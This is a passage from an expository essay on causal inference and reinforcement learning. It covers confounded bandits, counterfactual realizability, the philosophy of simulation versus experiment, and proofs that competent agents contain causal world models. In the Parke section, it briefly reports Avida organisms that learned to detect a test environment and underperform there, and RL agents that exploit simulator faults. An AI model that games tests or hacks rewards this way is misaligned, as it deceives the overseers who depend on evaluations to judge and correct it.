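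The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. The 28 people who did die without taking it account for all of those deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore exactly 1, whereas a standard calculation from the trial alone gives 12.5%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and in practice sampling error would make the result less exact.

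Their formulas also work on the earlier drug example. A trial alone puts the PNS between 0 and 25%. Adding the hospital's records narrows this to between 4% and 15%, and the true value is 7.5%. The improvement is greater for patients who went without the drug and died. Of these patients, 2% would have lived if they had taken it. The trial alone allows any figure from 0 to 100%, and the two sources together allow at most 7%.

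Hindsight can also matter for future decisions if the hidden circumstances persist. Tian and Pearl consider someone in the lawsuit data who has survived without the drug and is thinking of starting it. The observational and trial data together place this person's risk of death between 0.2% and 3.1%. The separate death rates, 0.2% among users and 1.6% in the trial, don't apply directly because the person's history is evidence about how they would react. This assumes that the person's susceptibility stays the same. Tian and Pearl find such stability plausible for a patient's genes or a faulty machine but less so for an economy. An agent whose environment draws fresh noise at every step gains much less from such calculations.

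The records help because people chose for reasons that the trial removed. Knowing every cause of its own actions makes an online agent's estimates causal, but it also deprives the agent of this second source of evidence about what would have happened, because its records and its experiments are then the same data.

### A casino that pays by inclination

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) uses an invented casino to show that an agent that doesn't know all the causes of its own choices can get the second source back. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and immediately receives a reward. The casino has two machines, and it has discovered that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though the gamblers don't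 know this. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their payouts. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

| Situation | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

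Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout of at least 30%, so inspectors send random players to random machines and find that each machine pays exactly 30%. The casino passes the inspection even though it pays its real customers half the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms compare the machines' average payouts, which are equal, so they do no better than the inspectors' players.

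Gamblers can fix this by stopping just before they play, noting which machine they were about to choose, and only then picking one at random. Sorting the results by inclination shows how often each group wins on each machine. Gamblers who go against their inclination win 45% of the time. With two machines, this can also be calculated from the figures already given. Half of the inspectors' players on machine 1 were inclined to play it and won 15% of the time, so the other half must have won 45% of the time to bring the average to 30%.

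In symbols, the agent stops looking for the action $a$ with the highest $E[Y \mid do(a)]$ and looks for the one with the highest

$$E[Y_a \mid X = x],$$

where $x$ is the action it was inclined to take and $Y_a$ is the reward that action $a$ would bring. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this the regret decision criterion. They tested it with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each action as often as the evidence so far makes it likely to be the best. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary version had an average total regret of about 150, which is what random play would produce. A version that treated the inclination as one more observed variable had a regret of 11. The full method, which also started out with the known payouts for following one's inclination, had a regret of about 1.

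Most of the gain therefore came from recording the inclination. The 2015 paper warns that an inclination is not just any extra variable, because conditioning on the wrong variable can introduce bias and choosing safe ones takes causal knowledge. The general warning is fair, but a recorded inclination is an observed cause of what the gambler would have done, and randomising among people who share it is an ordinary experiment on that group. The quantity is counterfactual in Pearl's notation because it concerns people who were about to do something else. It is still a what-if query, because it doesn't condition on whether the gambler actually won.

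Unlike these gamblers, programs have no hidden motives, so the method seems most useful for a system that advises people or takes over from them, and can ask them what they were about to do.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, examine the limits of such tricks. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions lets an experimenter measure all its variables together on a single unit, such as one patient or one round of a game. Their main assumption is that a unit can pass through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it, and even an antidote might leave the patient with a changed tolerance.

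This assumption permits more than ordinary randomisation. Suppose a program issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and auditors suspect that it is biased against red cars. Repainting cars would not isolate the bias, because other road users might react to a red car and so change how fast it goes. The auditors can instead edit the footage so that a blue car appears red in the program's input, while the driving stays the same. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation. It changes the value that one mechanism receives and keeps the original value for everything else.

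They give an algorithm that determines whether a distribution is realizable, given a causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can do, and they prove that it is always correct. If the experimenter can make every such separate change, the distribution is realizable if and only if none of the variables that the quantities of interest depend on must take its value under two different sets of conditions.

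The casino's quantity passes the test because it requires the inclination $X$ and the reward $Y_a$ from the machine actually played, and each arises once. The joint distribution of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, which the PNS requires, fails whenever the action affects the outcome, because the same outcome would have to arise twice. Hindsight counterfactuals fail for the same reason, since they combine the actual outcome with the outcome of another action. Pearl's argument therefore has exceptions, including what-if queries and some more elaborate comparisons, but it still holds for his central case.

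The extra comparisons can improve decisions. In another invented example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily limit and suspects that the platform is exploiting her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her computer, and on 70% if she picks a device at random. Taking her inclination into account raises this to 75%. She reaches 80% if she also logs in on a random device first and checks which advertisements appear, which gives her a further clue to the hidden factors, before choosing a device for the rest of the evening.

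These methods need a correct causal diagram and a practical way to make the separate changes. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) develop bandit algorithms that choose among such actions. They specify the experimental capabilities required because a counterfactual can be clearly defined mathematically even when no experimenter can access it. The once-only rule is an assumption about physical units, whereas a programmer can rerun a simulated episode with the same random numbers.

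## The view that simulated trials only draw out what was programmed in

The code and the random numbers fix everything that happens in a simulated episode. Some philosophers of science conclude that running a simulation is a way of reasoning rather than experimenting. On their view, a simulation works out what its assumptions imply, as a long calculation would. If they are right, engineers who make a robot fall ten thousand times in a physics engine learn what follows from their own equations but get no new evidence about how real robots fall.

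### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012) claims in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* that anyone can rewrite a simulation as an argument that supports the result exactly as well. The premises give the starting state and the rules of change, and the conclusion gives the state at some later time. Beisbart also claims that running the simulation amounts to going through this argument.

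Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, illustrate the idea with a swinging pendulum. A simple program assumes that the acceleration stays constant for a short time $\Delta t$. If the pendulum has length $L$ and starts at rest at an angle $\theta_0$, its next angle is

$$\theta(\Delta t) = \theta_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{g}{L}\,\sin\theta_0\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

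where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A one-metre pendulum that starts at 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, is at 0.477 radians a tenth of a second later. The program then repeats the calculation from the new position and speed. Each step is a deduction from the law of motion and an approximation. If the programmer had entered the moon's gravity by mistake, the steps would follow just as strictly, but the answer would be wrong for a pendulum on earth.

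Chance seems to be a problem for this account, because nobody deduces how a coin will land. Monte Carlo methods use random numbers, so they look more like experiments than deductions, and some geneticists who use them have thought of them that way. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on these methods. The simulator draws random noise, the agent explores at random, and its value estimates are averages over many noisy trials.

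Beisbart and Norton reply that a simulation could produce knowledge in only two ways. One is discovery, which requires contact with the world, as when Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops in an electric field. The other is inference, which transforms knowledge that someone already has. A Monte Carlo program may take its random numbers from a Geiger counter, which is a kind of contact with the world, but nobody runs the program to learn about the counter. A roulette wheel or a few lines of code would work as well if the numbers followed the same distribution. Millikan could not have discovered the electron's charge if he had replaced his oil drops with numbers from a formula.

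In their main example, they estimate $\pi/4$, which is about 0.7854, by averaging $\sqrt{1 - x^2}$ over random values of $x$ between 0 and 1. One run gave 0.816 with 100 random numbers, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000. Written as an argument, the estimate has three premises: the random numbers are evenly spread, the average of $\sqrt{1 - x^2}$ over them is 0.785, and such an average very probably lies close to the true value. Chance affects the argument only through the words "very probably", and it matters less as the sample grows. A simulation of a pollen grain jittering in water works the same way. Each simulated path adds up 1,000 random steps, and the average over many paths estimates an expected position that the model's probabilities had already fixed.

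An agent's estimate of the return from an action is also this kind of average. For the engineers, trial and error in a simulator would then be an indirect way to compute a number that the simulator's code and the agent's policy already determine.

### Three conditions on experiments

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, approaches the question from the other direction, by asking what an experiment is. A person is experimenting on a system X only if they

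1. intervene on X,
2. observe X, and
3. do both chiefly in order to learn how X behaves and how it reacts to the intervention.

The third condition rules out a potter at work, who intervenes on the clay and watches it closely but uses what she sees only to shape the pot. If she wanted to find out about a new sort of clay, she might be experimenting.

When an astronomer simulates the formation of galaxies, the system she is experimenting on could be either the computer or the galaxies. Beisbart's non-observation argument is directed at the claim that it is the computer. The astronomer looks at numbers or pictures and takes them to be about model galaxies. She usually has no idea what states the processor went through, and if a network assigns her job to a machine at random, she may not even know which machine ran it. She therefore doesn't observe the hardware in the sense of finding anything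 out about it. The claim that she is experimenting on the galaxies looks even weaker, since typing in initial conditions does nothing to real galaxies and looking at the screen is not a way of observing them.

Beisbart also argues that simulations are over-controlled, by which he means that the assumptions needed to run them already imply the result. In the 1880s, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that many physicists then thought carried light. They needed many assumptions to build their apparatus and interpret its readings, but these left open whether they would detect any motion. Anyone simulating the experiment would have to specify the earth's speed through the ether, zero or otherwise, and the outcome would follow from that number.

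One might object that the results of many real experiments also follow from known laws. For example, someone who knows the equations that govern a fluid but can't solve them may pour some of the fluid to see what happens. Beisbart answers that a person who had never heard of the equations could run the same experiment, but a simulation of the fluid can't run without them.

A simulation alone therefore cannot refute the assumptions built into it. Suppose engineers believe that softer feet give a robot better grip on wet tiles, and they write the friction formula accordingly. A million simulated steps will show better grip with softer feet even if the belief is false, an error that tests on real tiles could reveal. Randomising the actions in a simulated trial prevents confounding within the trial, but it does not correct a mistaken causal assumption in the equations.

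Beisbart thinks his argument from over-control is his most interesting but also the most open to objection. It depends on a firm distinction between the assumptions a study needs and those the researcher merely happens to hold. That distinction is different for a learning agent than for a scientist.

He accepts that simulations resemble experiments. He proposes that they can model possible experiments, with choosing initial conditions standing in for intervention and reading outputs standing in for observation. But he says a modelled experiment is not an experiment, just as fake snow is not snow.

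### Rutherford's gold foil

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, argues that for many questions an experiment is a better source of knowledge than a simulation. Roush compares two researchers who ask the same question, are equally skilled and have the same background knowledge. One runs an experiment and the other writes a simulation, with as much computing power as necessary.

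Roush's example is the question of what happens to alpha particles shot at a gold foil a few atoms thick, which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden investigated in 1909. Physicists knew that alpha particles were helium atoms without their electrons and about 8,000 times as heavy as an electron. They also knew that atoms contained electrons but were electrically neutral, so atoms had to contain positive charge too. They did not know where in the atom this charge was, and the leading model, J. J. Thomson's, spread it evenly throughout.

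An experimenter shoots alpha particles at gold foil and records where they hit a screen around it. Some bounce almost straight back. This happens whether or not the experimenter knows how an atom is built, and the experimenter can recognise it as scattering by gold atoms without knowing that. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained the results by proposing that the atom has a nucleus.

The other researcher can program the mass and charge of the particles and the force between charges. But the program also needs a rule for how a simulated atom affects a particle that reaches it. That rule depends on where the atom's positive charge is, which the programmer has to guess. Some particles would bounce back from an atom with a nucleus, but none would from Thomson's atom unless the programmer also made it extremely small. The programmer could run both versions, but comparing them would not show which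 kind of atom gold is made of. Roush likens this to Thomson and Rutherford working out the consequences of their models mathematically.

The experiment has this advantage under two conditions. The answer must depend on something the experimenter does not know and does not need to know to interpret the result. The sample must also belong to a kind whose members share this unknown feature. Gold atoms meet the second condition very well. Tyres of one model meet it because the factory makes them alike, so a road test of a few is informative about the rest, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret. People meet it less well, since a drug that is safe for people with healthy livers may harm patients with hepatitis.

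Roush accepts that a simulation is as good as an experiment when everything relevant is known. But when something relevant is unknown, Roush argues, the simulation is always "one step behind", because its programmer needs to know more than the experimenter does.

The argument applies directly to robots. To simulate a warehouse floor, a programmer has to specify how slippery it is, which an engineer testing a walking robot on the real floor doesn't need to know. A programmer who doesn't think of dust will leave it out, and the simulated robot won't slip on it. But results from the real floor carry over to other floors only if they are alike in the ways that affect the robot's walking.

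### Replies in defence of simulation

The philosopher Wendy Parker understands experiments much as Beisbart does, but maintains that a simulation study is an experiment on a programmed computer. Beisbart reports her concern that people who ignore the physical machine will misunderstand when to trust its results, since hardware can fail and a change of hardware may require changes to the simulation. He replies that this makes the computer a tool that needs to work properly. A fault can also spoil the retrieval of a stored file, which nobody considers an experiment.

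In *Computer simulations as experiments* (2008), Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert argue that simulations are informative about their targets because of the way people interpret the computer's states as values of variables and then as properties of the target, not because simulations run on physical machines. Despite the paper's title, this puts them at odds with Parker. Even if Parker is right, the experiment is on a computer, and somebody still has to show that the galaxies or the robots behave as the computer does.

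Parker also points out that some simulations are better than any experiment people can actually do. A physical model of the weather may contain real air and water and still be less reliable than a good program. Roush answers that this concerns which experiments are feasible, not what an experiment would show if someone could do it. That answer is fair in principle, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't let a real robot fall ten thousand times.

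Much of the debate concerns materials. Mary Morgan and Francesco Guala argue that experiments support stronger conclusions than simulations because the object in the laboratory is made of the same material as the one outside it. Roush agrees that experiments are superior but rejects this explanation, noting that a ball and a tyre can both be rubber and behave differently. Generalising from the gold foil was justified because gold atoms are alike in their unknown properties as well as their known ones.

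Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, rejects both the explanation and the general claim of superiority. Parke's main example is Richard Lenski's long-running study of bacterial evolution, which began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. In three of them, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold within 10,000 generations. The researchers suggested that the same mechanism might operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, close relatives of the laboratory bacteria.

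They also found that cell size changed in jumps. In one population it stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, then levelled off again. They used this to suggest an explanation for bursts of change in the fossil record. This second inference depends on how beneficial mutations spread through a population, and hardly at all on what the organisms are made of. Parke argues that since one experiment can support such different inferences, calling something an experiment doesn't settle how strong its conclusions are.

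Parke also rejects the the idea that only experiments can really surprise people. The users of Avida, a program in which "digital organisms" copy themselves and compete for computing resources, once wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran a copy of each mutant in a test environment and killed any organism whose copy did better than before. The population kept adapting anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and perform worse there. Reinforcement learning agents surprise their designers in a similar way when they exploit faults in a simulator.

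Morgan holds that models may surprise researchers but only experiments can confound them, since a modeller can always trace an odd result back to the model. Parke replies that simple rules can also have hidden powers. In Sugarscape, agents on a grid look for the nearest rich supply of sugar, move there and eat. These rules produce migrations and unequal distributions of wealth. Parke concedes that physical systems are better for finding hidden molecular mechanisms. Barbara McClintock, for example, discovered while studying maize that genes can move along a chromosome. A program that kept every gene in its place could not have led to that discovery.

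Parke and Roush disagree less than their titles suggest. Parke agrees that experiments tend to be better when researchers know little about the target, as with a new combination of drugs. But chemists already know enough about the effect of swapping one atom for another in a familiar molecule that a simulation is as good. Roush would accept both points. They mostly disagree about whether "it's only a simulation" is ever a good reason for doubt before looking at the details. Roush's argument seems to justify the doubt when someone can name a relevant unknown or has good reason to suspect one. This is usually the case in robotics, where friction and wear are obvious candidates.

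Florian Boge, in *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018), disagrees with Beisbart more directly. Boge grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them as arguments or gain knowledge from them the way they do from arguments. He calls them surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system because they can exploit its connection to the right one.

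The difference from Beisbart's modelled experiments affects how one classifies other kinds of simulation. Engineers can study a fluid by building an electric circuit that obeys equations of the same form. Beisbart accepts that this is a real experiment on the circuit, but denies that a scientist running a computer simulation is experimenting on anything. Boge finds this distinction arbitrary. On either view, a conclusion about the fluid is reliable only to the extent that the stand-in matches the fluid.

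The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) describes a debate that swung for about 25 years between treating simulations as models and treating them as experiments. It reports that some philosophers now prefer to see them as scientific instruments. Scientists refine and calibrate an instrument at length before relying on it. This fits robot engineering fairly well, since engineers adjust a simulator against measurements from a real machine.

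### New knowledge from known rules

Herbert Simon wrote that "a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it", a remark that Roush quotes and partly disputes. The program that produces the results combines a theory with approximations, analogies and pieces of older code. Researchers check the program separately from the theory, and when its predictions fail, they usually revise the program rather than the theory. "What was programmed in" may therefore include things that nobody believes about the world, such as the artificial particles in some simulations of the universe, which cosmologists do not think exist.

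Someone can know the rules of a simulation without knowing everything that follows from them. Beisbart himself says that a sound argument can provide new knowledge, because people don't believe everything that their beliefs imply. An argument can do this even if it is too long for a person to follow. Beisbart and Norton cite Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, for which a computer solved about 100,000 separate problems. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and could not vouch for every part.

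Go is the clearest case in reinforcement learning of simulated trials revealing unknown consequences of programmed rules. The rules fit on a page and determine which moves win, yet programs that play against themselves have found strong moves that human masters had overlooked. These discoveries are about the real game because the simulator and the target system are the same.

Engineers may know the forces at each of a robot's joints but not which gait will keep it upright on a slope. They can learn from a simulation that shorter steps prevent falls. If the simulation's assumptions about the joints and ground are accurate enough, this is new causal knowledge about the real robot, even though it was implicit in what the engineers already believed. The simulation cannot provide evidence that those assumptions are accurate.

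In practice, people are often content to rely on evidence from simulations. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) observes that we build things on it, although we might not think it can confirm a scientific theory.

### The agent and its designer

Beisbart, Roush and Parke write about scientists who run simulations. None of them applies their arguments to agents that learn inside simulations, and doing so gives a different result.

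The simulator's code, the agent's code and the starting value of the random-number generator determine everything that happens in a training run. The agent usually has no access to these and receives only observations and rewards. Suppose the designer gives a simulated cart a mass of 2 kilograms, ignores friction, and lets the agent push it with a force of 4 newtons. The designer can calculate that the cart will gain 2 metres per second every second. The agent has to push the cart to find out, because beforehand it cannot rule out that the cart is ten times heavier.

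Beisbart's first two conditions seem to hold. The agent's push changes the state of the running simulator, and its next observation is a reading of that state, so the agent intervenes on and observes the same object. The non-observation argument has less force here than it did for the astronomer, who was not observing the computer because she took its output to be about galaxies. An agent that has only dealt with the simulator has no real cart for its inputs to be about.

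The agent's trial is not over-controlled either. The simulator's rules imply the result, but the agent can push the cart without knowing them, just as a person can pour a fluid without knowing the equations. Beisbart makes a related point that a scientist modelling an experiment must have assumptions that fix the result, but nobody needs those assumptions to carry out the experiment within the imagined world. A learning agent comes close to being an actual experimenter inside such a world.

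Beisbart and Norton make an exception for physical randomisers whose distribution nobody knows, and would not object to calling their use a real experiment. The distribution of the simulator's noise is similarly unknown to the agent, though the designer knows it. A simulation can therefore show that the agent's estimates are wrong, but not that the designer's assumptions are.

This holds only for an agent that lacks the rules. A Go program that uses the rules to search through possible continuations works out their consequences, as Beisbart's scientist does. A Dyna agent both acts in the environment, where the results can contradict its learned model, and practises inside the model, where they can't.

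The agent may not count as an experimenter. Beisbart requires the thing experimented on to be real and to exist in space and time, and he doubts that anyone can literally intervene on a mathematical model. A running program seems to meet this requirement, but a critic could insist that only the hardware does. Beisbart also takes intervention to be intentional, carried out by someone who knows what they are doing and to what. Whether any current agent meets that standard is contentious, so the first two conditions support at most the claim that an agent may be experimenting on its simulator.

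The third condition is harder to meet. An agent that learns only to increase its reward resembles the potter, because it uses what it finds out about the cart to push it better. Some algorithms come closer to experimenting part of the time. The algorithm modelled on a randomised trial, for example, spends its opening episodes only gathering information. It later uses that information to increase its reward, but clinical trials also serve a further purpose and are still experiments. An epsilon-greedy agent switches between gathering information and pursuing reward from one step to the next.

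In curiosity-driven exploration, the designer rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Such an agent pushes the cart because it can't yet predict what the cart will do, which is much closer to an experimenter's reason. Unlike an experimenter, though, an agent with a crude version of this reward may keep returning to a source of pure noise, where there is nothing to learn.

An agent's goal affects what it investigates, but not whether its estimates are causal. A potter trying to make a bowl still learns what pressing does to clay, and the proof that an online agent's estimates are causal does not depend on the agent's goal. But a potter who only makes bowls may never find out how clay behaves when stretched thin, and an agent that only seeks reward will leave most of its simulator unexamined.

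The rules of a learned world model are millions of fitted numbers that nobody can read as statements about carts or patients. Its designers, much like the agent, therefore have to try things in the model to find out what it predicts, and they may discover a pattern in the records that nobody had noticed. The results still follow from the records and the fitting method, so any confounding in the records carries over to trials inside the model.

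## The view that general competence requires a causal model

Some researchers argue that an agent that succeeds in a wide enough range of situations must have a causal model of its environment, whether the model came from experiments, records or a programmer. If they are right, testing an agent would be enough to establish that it has causal knowledge, without first deciding whether a simulated trial is a real experiment.

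An early version of this idea is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. It proves only that some optimal regulator is a fixed function from states to actions, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. This is much weaker than the usual interpretation, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The function could prescribe the same action in every state, which would hardly be a model. More recent theorems link more demanding kinds of competence to more definite models.

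### Adapting to changes in the environment

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and on the environment. They make four main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the reward.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
- Someone may change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value, shifting it, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows what the change is but can't retrain.
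- After every such change, the agent's regret stays below a set limit.

They prove that if the regret is zero, the agent's policies determine a complete causal model of everything that affects the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for all these changes.

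The earlier example of the barometer and the umbrella shows how the proof works. It fits the first assumption because umbrellas don't affect the weather. The agent in that example couldn't move the barometer's needle, but the theorem is about an agent that would still choose well if someone else moved it.

Suppose storms occur on 10% of days and 80% of low readings come before a storm. Taking an umbrella gains the agent 3 points in a storm and loses it 1 point on a dry day, so the agent should take it whenever the chance of a storm is above 1/4. Now suppose the agent knows that someone has pushed the needle down. If the needle doesn't affect the weather, the chance of a storm is still 10%, and the agent should leave the umbrella at home. An agent that relied on the correlation would take it and lose 0.6 points a day on average.

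Leaving the umbrella shows only that the agent is acting on a probability below 1/4. To find the exact figure, an analyst can look at how the agent responds to random mixtures of two changes. With probability $q$, someone pushes the needle down and leaves the weather alone. Otherwise, someone pushes the needle down and also causes a storm. The needle is low either way, so looking at it doesn't help. If $p$ is the chance of a storm when only the needle has moved, the agent should take the umbrella as long as

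$$q\,p + (1 - q) > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the agent should stop taking the umbrella when $q$ reaches 5/6. An analyst who sees the switch at 5/6 can work out that $p$ is 0.1. The analyst then repeats the procedure with the needle pushed up. If the switch comes at the same point, the needle has no effect on storms. Nobody has to cause a real storm, because the theorem is about what the agent would do.

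The full proof starts with the variables that affect the reward directly and works back through their causes. At each step it changes one variable while holding all the others fixed, to test whether that variable is a direct cause. The theorem has exceptions, but they have measure zero, like those to the causal hierarchy theorem. For instance, a variable that affects how much the reward varies but not its average never changes the best decision, so the agent's choices can't reveal it. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it can recover the causal model from an agent's policies.

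The theorem doesn't cover how the agent got its information. The policies for all these changes amount to a large set of answers about interventions, which records alone would almost never provide. Richens and Everitt accept that if the training data are compatible with more than one causal model, the agent can't learn which is correct and so can't adapt reliably. Training on rewards from many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't ensure that it will. The barometer agent could earn the highest possible reward on ordinary days and still do badly once someone touched the needle.

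The first assumption rules out most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

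Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences. For every goal up to a set length, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines all the transition probabilities, to within an error that shrinks as the goals get longer.

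Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are model-free, meaning that they learn a policy or values such as $Q(s, a)$ without learning to predict the next state. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent trained this way would still implicitly contain a model if it became good at achieving enough goals.

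Their method of extracting the model relies on bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed 70% of the time, and an analyst who doesn't know this figure wants to find it. The analyst gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- move left first, then try to pick up the cup ten times and succeed at most $k$ times, or
- move right first, then try ten times and succeed more than $k$ times.

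The goal also fixes how the robot must grasp the cup, so the robot can't fail on purpose. Its only real decision is the first move, which shows which outcome it is relying on.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 95% | Right |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

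A robot that always makes the better bet switches from right to left at $k = 7$. The analyst can infer from this that the robot's chance of picking up the cup is between about 65% and 74%, because a robot with a lower chance would switch earlier and one with a higher chance would switch later. With 100 tries, the robot would switch at 70, which would narrow the range to 69.4% to 70.4%. Richens and colleagues get a single estimate by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of tries, which gives 65% for ten tries and 69.5% for a hundred. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields the whole transition function.

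A less competent robot reveals less. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may bet on "at most 6", because a 35% chance of success is more than half of 65%. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, if $p$ is the true probability, $\hat{p}$ is the switching point divided by the number of tries, and $N$ is the number of tries, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{N(1 - \delta)}}.$$

For the cup with a $\delta$ of 0.5, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points with 100 tries and 0.65 points with 10,000. So even a mediocre agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can maintain that level of performance on very long goals.

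Rare events are an exception. If an attempt has a one in a thousand chance of tipping over the table, the same formula with 100 tries allows an error more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning about such events, even harmful ones.

Goals that depend only on the next state require no model. To choose between two grips for a single attempt, a robot only needs to know which is more reliable. It would make the same choice whether their success rates were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that for goals of this kind, knowing even an optimal policy does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

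An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random action. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. However, the agents had been programmed to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but doesn't show that model-free agents contain one.

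### Agents that are good only on average

The 2025 proof assumes an agent that is competent at every goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Few real agents are that competent, and many choose partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over the betting goals and allows random choices.

Suppose the two sides of a bet have chances of $\frac{1}{2} + m$ and $\frac{1}{2} - m$, and the agent picks the worse side with probability $w$. Its regret, as a share of the best achievable chance of success, is

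$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

At $k = 6$ in the cup example, $m$ is 0.15, so an agent that bets on the wrong side 20% of the time has a regret of about 9%. Low regret therefore means that the agent rarely bets wrong when the odds are lopsided. When the odds are close to even, a wrong bet adds little regret, so we can infer almost nothing from regret about how often the agent bets wrong.

Such an agent has no clear switching point, so Nayebi adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than $k$" for every $k$ from 0 to $N$. Suppose the robot always makes this bet for $k$ up to 4, makes it with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at $k$ = 5, 6, 7 and 8, and never makes it after that. The sum is 7, the same as for a robot that switches cleanly at 7, so the estimate is again 65%.

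Nayebi's weaker assumption limits how small the error is guaranteed to be. In the 2025 theorem, longer goals can make the error as small as one likes, but Nayebi's bound has a second term that depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink with longer goals. If the average regret is 5%, the bound on the average error never falls below 5 percentage points. This makes sense, since an agent can do well on average while being badly wrong about a few transitions.

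To call the extracted probabilities causal, Nayebi also assumes that choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Schulte and Poupart's argument supports this assumption for an agent that knows all the causes of its own choices. The probabilities then describe the effects of interventions, but Nayebi proves that they don't determine hindsight counterfactuals. The proof uses the same pair of models as the earlier coin example, and an agent that is optimal under one is also optimal under the other. Perfect performance on the betting goals therefore doesn't answer Pearl's objection, except where transitions involve no chance.

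Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of the state. Their choices can reveal what they expect to observe after a series of actions, though they may not reveal the hidden transition probabilities. Simple bets for or against an event are not enough, because an agent should bet on the event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If an agent makes no mistakes with ten lotteries whose chances range from 5% to 95% in equal steps, its choices reveal the probability to within 5 percentage points.

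### What an agent has to remember

In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent knows how its environment has changed. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to infer this from experience, and ask what the agents' memories must contain.

Their first theorem covers pairs of environments that require different actions at the same junction. An agent's memory and goal determine how likely it is to choose each action, so an agent with the same memory in both environments would choose "up" equally often in both, and would often be wrong in at least one. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must therefore reach the junction with a different memory in each. Nayebi proves a similar result for any two histories that end in the same observation but require opposite bets.

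Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent receives the direction of its goal, up or down, but the up and down controls are swapped in one of the two environments. A network without memory reached the correct goal in 19% of episodes. One that also received its last few states and actions reached it in 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached it in 75% and 78%. A network without memory that received a label for the environment reached the correct goal every time.

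The theorem explains why the first network could not do well in both environments, but not why it did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Yamin and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to conflicting training signals that kept the network from settling on either arm of the fork. Lack of information may not fully explain the recurrent networks' failures either, because a recurrent network with the label also reached only 78%.

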